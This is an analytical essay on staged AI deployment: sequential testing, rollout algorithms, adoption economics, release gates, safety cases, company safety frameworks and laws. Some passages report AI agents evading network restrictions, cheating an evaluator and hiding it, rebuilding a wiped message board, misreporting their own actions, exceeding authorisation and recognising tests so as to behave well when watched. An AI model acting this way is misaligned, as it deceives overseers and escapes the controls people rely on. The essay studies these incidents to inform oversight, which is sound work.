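During a long stage, people may be tempted to check the results as they arrive. A standard statistical test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, but only if the analyst checks once. If the analyst checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first result that passes the usual threshold, the chance of a false finding is about 14 percent. With 50 checks, roughly one a week for a year, it is about 32 percent. The chance grows more slowly than the number of checks because successive checks share most of their data.

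Group-sequential tests deal with this by setting the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. A single test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors (a measure of how much the result would vary by chance). With five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming version requires about 4.56 standard errors at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Only a very large difference can end the trial at the first look, and the final limit is barely stricter than that of a single test. The total chance of a false finding across the five looks stays at 5 percent.

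In a staged deployment, expanding too early usually does more damage than pausing needlessly, so the threshold for expanding should be strict at early checks. A developer that checks results every Friday and expands after the first good week has many chances to expand because of a lucky result. The threshold for pausing can be looser, especially if a pause does little harm.

Clinical trials sometimes fix their warning limits in a table before they start. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a vein treatment for multiple sclerosis, sets 4 percent as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events and requires the investigators to consider stopping if the data make it at least 90 percent likely that the true rate is higher. Two events among the first 27 patients (7.4 percent) would trigger this, as would 20 among 388 (5.2 percent).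 The investigators derived these limits from Bayesian probability, which updates an initial belief as data come in, rather than from the O'Brien-Fleming method. With either method, a small sample has to show a worse result than a large one to prompt action.

Clean-record rules need similar protection. Suppose a developer may expand after one million uses without a serious event, and may restart the count whenever one occurs. A system with a true rate of three serious events per million uses has a 5 percent chance of passing on any one attempt, and about a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The rule has to limit the number of attempts or require a longer clean run after each failure.

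### An algorithm that chooses the next step

Software companies already release many updates in phases. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that sets the size of each phase based on what happened in earlier ones.

1. The company sets a budget, which is the largest total loss it will accept, and a tolerance, which is the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget.
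2. It divides the tolerance among the stages. With a tolerance of 5 percent and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.51 percent, because 0.9949 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.95.
3. In each stage, the company gives the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the rest. The difference between the groups shows the effect of the update.
4. The algorithm estimates how much of the budget is gone and how uncertain that estimate is. It then finds the largest group for the next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share of the tolerance.
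5. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version in that stage. If the risk is low, the group grows to half of all users, the size that gives the most precise comparison.

Step 4 requires solving a quadratic equation, so a company can run it quickly. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated releases with a tolerance of 5 percent. For four kinds of data, it exceeded the budget in only about 1.2 percent of runs. They also simulated an update that was harmful at first and improved over time. Saving some of the budget in the early stages let the company expand the release faster once the update became beneficial.

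They then compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individuals because privacy rules prevented them from accessing individual records. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set an explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it limited how much of the budget it used early on. Li and colleagues suggest that such comparisons can be used to infer the budget and tolerance implied by a past release. A regulator could use the same method to estimate how much loss a developer had, in effect, been willing to accept.

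The algorithm failed when the update's effect got worse at every stage. It predicted each stage's effect from earlier, milder stages, so losses exceeded the budget more often than the tolerance allowed. A harm that builds up with use has this pattern. The basic version also adds up gains and losses, so small benefits to thousands of people could cancel out one person's lost savings. A regulator would probably want to count the harms separately.

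Later work on self-driving cars examines how much an old record still counts after something has changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises research by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on reusing evidence from before a software change when there is reason to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves to a new setting with fewer dangerous situations. In its numerical example, 200 clean runs in the new setting alone give about 84 percent confidence that the car is safe enough there. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises that to about 90 percent. Further runs from the old setting add very little, because they cannot make the assessor more confident that the two settings are comparable. An AI developer that moves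 an assistant from office work to banking should expect a similar limit.

### Does uncertainty favour going slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a "disaster", after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a more capable tool does more harm in the wrong hands.

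The longer a technology goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. In the main example, the chance that the technology is flawed starts at 20 percent, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to show. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch to the technology when its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on the probabilities that there is a flaw, that it shows that year, and that the sector cannot switch back. At the start these are 20, 5 and 50 percent, and their product is half a percent a year.

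On these assumptions, the best path starts slowly and accelerates, with the least dangerous sectors switching first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output under the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should therefore be slower when progress is faster, at least when the possible damage is large. Faster progress makes a permanent mistake more harmful, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-term benefits that follow.

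The 60-year figure is sensitive to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4 percent a year, only slightly more than the faster growth rate. At that discount rate, a permanent loss that grows at 3.8 percent a year is worth 500 times its first-year value, compared with 71 times if it grows at 2.6 percent. They also assume that the new technology is initially no better than the old one. Putting their numbers into their condition for switching shows that no sector should begin to switch until about year 18 in the slower-growth case, or year 9 in the faster one. If AI is already much more productive in some jobs, those jobs should switch sooner. They describe their conclusions as a first attempt, to be interpreted with caution.

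In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans challenges a different assumption, that society learns about a technology's harm over time, however little it uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

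Suppose the damage would be four times the benefit, and the planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. A planner who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If the planner can learn by doing and can reverse the decision, adopting everywhere at once is worthwhile if the chance is below about 39 percent. Between those two thresholds, society would expect to lose in the first period, but it would find out whether the technology was harmful and could then keep or drop it.

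If adoption is permanent, the same planner should be more careful. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the best first step is to adopt in about 69 percent of the economy. With a 27 percent chance, the best first step falls to about 45 percent, although a planner who could not learn would not adopt at all. The table summarises how the chance to learn changes the best speed.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
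|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and mild pessimists adopt a little to find out |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

Both models therefore support caution when adoption is hard to reverse and testing can reveal the harm without wide use. They differ most over harms that only use can reveal. Acemoglu and Lensman think that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which is plausible for an AI system's ability to write malicious code. Gans replies that laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but can't show how people will adapt. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, and later help them with personal tuition.

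However, his model exaggerates how much use it takes to discover a harm. The chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption, so the planner has to adopt everywhere to be certain of it. The rule of three suggests that far fewer users are enough to detect harms that follow quickly from individual uses. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a well-monitored trial with 3,000 users has about a 95 percent chance of finding it, and the remaining billion users would add little. The model also assumes that any discovery comes before the second-period decision, which rules out the long delays that make fast growth dangerous.

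The practical recommendations of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman differ less than their models do. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Both arguments support a first stage just large enough to detect the harm being tested for.

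Acemoglu and Lensman add a reason why companies would not choose the right speed on their own. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology too early. The order in which sectors adopt it may also be wrong, because a use that is disastrous for society, such as AI-made disinformation on social media, can be profitable for the company. A tax at a single rate across the economy slows adoption but leaves the order unchanged. Barring use in the most dangerous sectors until the technology has a longer record can correct the order, if the regulator has some idea which sectors those are.

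### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the record, and the rule of three also assumes that uses are independent. Many uses of an AI assistant are not independent, because everyone relies on the same model. If a faulty update could make every copy of an assistant pay the same bill twice, a million uses without that failure in one day count as only one clean day. After 100 clean days, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of such a failure at 3 percent a day, however many people used the assistant. A tenfold expansion would not raise that chance, but it would make the failure ten times as large.

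A failure-free record is weaker evidence of reliability when an assessor suspects that the uses are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that such an assessor may gain confidence from a failure-free run at first and later lose it as the run continues. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. A few failures can increase confidence because they show that the tests can find faults.

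Attackers can also make a clean record misleading. Someone who discovers how to hijack an assistant gains little by trying it on 10,000 testers and would alert the developer by doing so. They have more to gain by waiting until the assistant has access to millions of bank accounts. The rate of attacks in a small stage is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a large one. A developer can pay experts to attack the system during the small stage, but the experts may not find the same weakness or have as much to gain as a real attacker.

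Some harms depend on how many people use a system at once. If two agents can cause trouble by interacting, ten times as many agents means about a hundred times as many pairs, so the ceiling for a tenfold step is closer to 300 events than 30. Other harms may not exist below a certain size. A navigation app saves 100 drivers time by sending them down a side street, but creates a traffic jam if it sends 10,000. Li and colleagues assume that one user's outcome never depends on which version another user has, so their algorithm could not detect this kind of problem. The same difficulty applies to accumulative risks.

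Nobody can learn the rate of the most severe catastrophes by letting them happen, because even one is too many. Aviation rules set a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure. Showing that an aircraft meets this limit from failure-free flying alone would take three billion hours, or one aircraft flying non-stop for more than 340,000 years, so the evidence has to come mainly from design, analysis and tests of individual parts.

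That evidence may be wrong. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) considers a safety analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is mistaken and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken. Operation without mishaps under strict monitoring gradually reduces that doubt. A separate backup argument can lower the estimated risk sooner. If other evidence showed that the chance was at most one in ten thousand even when the main analysis was wrong, the overall figure would fall to about one in a hundred thousand. For an AI agent, a hard limit on its permissions could provide that kind of backup.

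## Deciding whether the next stage may begin

Even after a well-run stage, someone has to review the results and decide whether to continue. A gate sets out in advance how they will decide. The table shows the seven parts of a gate for an invented case, in which a developer wants to expand access to an assistant that pays household bills, from one million people to ten million.

| Part | In the invented case |
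|---|---|
| Question | May ten million people use the bill-paying feature for the next six months? |
| Evidence | Disputed payments, a random sample of undisputed ones, and outside experts' attempts to hijack the assistant |
| Pass rule | At most one wrong payment in 100,000, and no successful hijacking |
| Safety margin | The developer must measure at most one in 300,000, because users may report only a third of errors |
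| Default | If nobody has decided by day 210, the feature stays at one million people |
| Decider and vetoes | The head of product decides. The head of security and an outside assessor can each refuse. |
| Outcome | Proceed, proceed with conditions, hold or withdraw |

The question has to name a system, a use and a limit, because no test can settle whether something is simply "safe". The answer also covers only one stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sealed environments and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once people use the model for practical work, the company depends more on the model's good behaviour. Proof that the sealed environment contained the model is therefore little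 help at the later reviews.

The developer should fix the pass rule before seeing the results. Ziosi and colleagues place this step in risk management planning, before any analysis. The pressure to change the rule is greatest when a model is close to the threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Thresholds that old may well need replacing. A company could avoid suspicion that it changed the rule to let a model pass by judging the waiting model under the old rule and applying the new one to its successor.

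A rule based on a precise number can still be a poor one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set limit of ability. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

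Defaults can differ between gates in the same company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring rule under which staff stop by default: they should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On releases, Fortune (2025) reports a charge by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead, that a company blog post tilted OpenAI the other way, towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

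There is a similar dispute about training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents along the way. Heelan thinks the company should first guarantee that training will not interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. If the damage isn't limited in this way, his argument no longer supports proceeding, and waiting is the better default.

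Of the four outcomes, a hold needs the most care because, without an end condition, it can turn into an unannounced ban or lapse into permission. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, it used the time for smaller runs and evaluations that could supply the missing evidence. A hold also requires a working means of stopping. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got round its network restrictions on 20 September. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

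### How much a pass tells the decider

Tests make two kinds of error, passing dangerous systems and failing safe ones. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 candidate systems are dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The second column of figures shows the results if the test catches only 30 percent of the dangerous systems because they often detect the test and behave well during it.

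| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass, out of 500 | 100 | 350 |
| Safe systems that pass, out of 9,500 | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Dangerous share of all systems that pass | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The working test cuts the danger from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, while the recognised test cuts it only to 3.9 percent. The pass rates are almost the same, 86.5 and 89 percent, so the developer could easily miss the change.

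The working test also fails 1,350 systems, 950 of which are safe. A manager who suspects that a failed model is safe will therefore be right about 70 percent of the time, and may be tempted to run the test again. If the errors on each attempt are independent and a model needs to pass only once in two tries, the share of passing systems that are dangerous rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percent. Requiring a model to pass two different tests would lower that share to about 0.3 percent, but would stop roughly twice as many safe systems as one test does. The second test would add much less protection against a model that can recognise both.

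All these figures also assume that 5 percent of candidates are dangerous, but nobody knows the rate for real models. If it were 20 percent, 5.3 percent of the candidates that passed the working test would be dangerous.

Models have already shown an interest in the tests they were given, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's brief on the incident, which says that agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built another within days of the evaluations restarting. These events make it unsafe to assume that a model under test will simply attempt the task it is set. They don't show how often a model passes because it has recognised a test, so they can't confirm or correct the 30 percent in the example.

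In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds above which such recognition blocks further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to omit its real reasons, including any remark that it is probably being tested. Even with that precaution, developers can apply a threshold only to the recognition they detect. InfoCom notes OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the same test may detect less with each new generation.

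### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, a developer has to combine different kinds of evidence. Engineers in some safety-critical industries do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about both developing and deploying a model.

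Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that such a case can use: the model cannot do the harm (inability), the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it (control), and the model is unlikely to try (alignment). The inability and alignment arguments are weaker if the model can recognise tests, because it may hide its abilities or behave well only while it is being watched. Test recognition weakens a control argument less, particularly if the argument rests on a hard limit, such as an agent having no route to the internet. People or other models still need to test the limit by trying to break it.

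OpenAI's September guidelines apply this thinking to reinforcement learning. Besides technical safeguards, they cover written dissents, approval by senior leaders, a way to pause or reverse a training run, and an account of the remaining risks. The dissents are pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why.

The guidelines did not require a safety case for a training run to continue. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also did not cover internal or external deployment. By November, the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

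Mowshowitz thinks the September plan, if fully carried out, would be far better than current practice. But he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can omit the one that matters. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give whoever decides on the next stage more evidence, since blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones.

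Another weakness of any safety case is that the developer is arguing for its own product. One remedy, included in the European Union's rules, is to make the developer write down what would prove its case wrong.

### Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are harms that the most capable models could spread widely through society or the EU market. Measure 4.1 governs how a developer judges those risks, and Measure 4.2 governs how it acts on that judgement.

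Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For some risks that tiers do not suit, it can choose other criteria. One such risk might be a gradual decline in how often people check what they read, since this depends little on a model's abilities.

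The judgement has to include a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have missed some of what the model can do, and users or attackers may get round the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50 of 100 hacking tasks. If earlier tests missed about ten tasks that models could do, and better tools usually add another ten within months, the developer should treat the tier as reached when a model completes 30.

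Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed with developing, marketing or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level and assess them again. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. A separate measure requires the developer to record its reasons for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

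It is fairly clear that a developer that cannot reach a judgement should wait by default, since it has not judged the risks acceptable. The weakness is that the developer judges its own model. It chooses the tiers, sets a margin "appropriate" to the risk and decides whether the model passes. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's reasons and can question them, but Measure 4.2 does not require anyone outside the company to agree before the model goes ahead.

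### What the companies' own policies commit them to

Companies' own frameworks give them even more discretion. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies. Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 percent, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of thresholds instead. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level of strength. If they cannot, the company pauses.

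The companies also divide authority differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes internal councils at Google DeepMind that review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under Anthropic's plan at that time, high-risk cases went to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

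Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. These gaps are harder to excuse than vague thresholds, because other industries have long appointed risk officers, while nobody yet knows how to measure every danger from an advanced model.

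### A gate that held and a pledge that did not

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions honestly and at staying within what the user had authorised.

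According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished. This improvement may be connected to the fault, since an agent that persists through obstacles can also exceed its limits. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A pass rule based on a single overall score could have let the gain in persistence cancel out the loss of restraint.

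The gate worked in that OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference. But the test was not very severe. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers already had a strong model, and OpenAI could keep the underlying model for further training. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and Altman called the decision "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people. Outsiders also cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, because Jain's account of the decision included no numerical threshold.

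A developer can loosen a gate before a model reaches it, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. Such promises were common at first. All three policies compared in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

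The case for that condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little. Rosenbacke and colleagues grant that a developer that stops while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had criticised companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, because standards could then weaken across the whole industry. If two companies are level and each has promised to pause only when it is well ahead, neither pauses. The promise therefore has no effect in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI has a similar but milder clause. AiNews quotes its 2025 statement that, after rigorous checks, it "may adjust" its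 requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A promise that a company will break under pressure offers little protection, and Anthropic was at least open about the change. It also chose to delay its next model in November, though no pledge required it to, but it could have decided otherwise. A gate is useful because it applies even when the company would prefer to go ahead, so the better remedy for a race is a condition that also binds the company's rivals.

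### Who should hold the veto

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. There are four main candidates to hold the power to refuse the next stage.

| Veto holder | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sees the evidence first and can stop a run within minutes | Gains from going ahead |
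| Board | Can overrule or replace management | Depends on management for most of its information |
| Outside evaluator | Need not profit from the release | Needs deep access, and may depend on the developer for fees |
| State | Can bind every company within its borders | Often slow, and may want powerful AI for its own purposes |

Managers may have different interests. Mowshowitz favours many veto points, and would give a veto to the board and technical staff as well as to the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist named in OpenAI's guidelines. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this arrangement to a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. They also cite the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line without fear of punishment. A veto works much less well if the person who uses it expects to lose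 a promotion.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outside evaluators can usually ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some evaluators permanent access like an employee's, which would help them see a problem but would not give them the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three steps towards giving outsiders that power. A company first publishes who can stop what, then signs a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, and eventually a law makes the arrangement binding. For the first step to count, the company must publish a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever used the stop, they would rather the company said so.

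In a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI argues that going ahead with AI that improves itself without human direction must depend on "informed democratic choices". This would mean accepting a refusal even if the company disagreed with it. However, OpenAI's proposal for common capability limits does not settle who would enforce them or what part governments would play.

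Who holds the veto can depend on the step. Managers can approve a small trial that they can reverse within minutes, provided that the head of safety can refuse. When a release exposes many people outside the company to a new AI capability, an outside evaluator should also have to agree. There is a good case for giving a public authority a veto over irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because everyone bears the consequences.

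An outside regulator with a veto has its own bias toward blocking systems, because it will face public anger if it approves a disastrous one, while few people will notice if it wrongly blocks a useful one. In the worked example, 950 of the 1,350 systems that failed the test were safe. A developer should therefore be able to appeal, receive a reply by a deadline, and have its model take a new test that it has not been exposed to. The system should stay at its present stage during the appeal.

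## Giving a checkpoint legal force

An outside evaluator or a public authority can block a release only if a contract or a law gives it that power. Most AI laws so far only require developers to supply information and leave the release decision to them. The designs differ on four questions.

1. What is the trigger? It might be an amount of training compute, a number of users or a planned launch.
2. What does the developer then owe? It might have to give notice, publish a plan, assess the risks or let officials test the model.
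3. Does the regulator have to agree before the developer goes ahead?
4. Can anyone stop the system, and on what grounds?

A law creates a gate only if it requires the regulator's agreement. Under other laws, the regulator may still be able to stop a dangerous system later.

### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due long before training ends.

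The Commission can also bring a model with less compute under these duties. It may consider how many registered users the model has and how far it has spread among businesses. The Act presumes a large impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission can therefore respond to growth in a model's use, but it has to choose to do so.

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code of Practice govern how a developer accepts or rejects a risk. The Code also covers when developers assess risks. Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or a system's tools and permissions.

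A company could therefore promise to test its model each time the number of users doubles, or it could use calendar dates instead. The Commission's AI Office can question the choice, but the Code does not require any trigger based on reach. So an assistant could grow from 100 million users to a billion on the same model without that growth triggering a test.

The main document due is the Model Report, in which the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later, so the AI Office may not see the complete argument until three weeks after customers get the model. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so the public may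 never see the argument.

A developer does not need the Commission to approve the report before releasing a model, but the Commission can act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

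Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### A trigger based on reach

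The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, comes closer to addressing products that grow without anyone deciding to expand them. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess their risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

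In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission suspected that the scheme was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched it without the required assessment. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU.

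The Commission could move quickly because it could easily show that the assessment was missing and did not first have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone. The result might have been different if TikTok had submitted a thin assessment on time. The law does not make a company wait for approval, so the Commission would have had to dispute the assessment's quality while people used the feature.

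The same law could apply to ChatGPT, at least in part. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and about 120 million over the next six months. Because the number of users nearly tripled between consecutive counts, the second count came too late for a decision to be made when the feature reached the threshold.

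After a service crosses 45 million users, its duties begin only once the Commission designates it, and it then has four months to comply. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The law's categories make designation awkward, because an assistant that searches the web, writes code and manages a diary is only partly a search engine. If the Commission designated the search feature alone, a new banking feature might fall outside the duty to assess.

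A Utah bill would have set a far lower user threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate.

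### A voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

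*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". Coverage therefore depends on a model's dangerous abilities rather than its compute or how widely it is used. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, and it hides from other countries what the NSA considers dangerous. But a developer can't tell from published rules whether its model is covered.

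The order sets up a voluntary framework and requires nothing of the developers of covered models. They can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that this period is counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release. If a company planned to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could start testing it on 2 August, two months before the public release.

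The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risk.

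### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most powerful models Anthropic offered. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and can apply to foreigners inside the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States".

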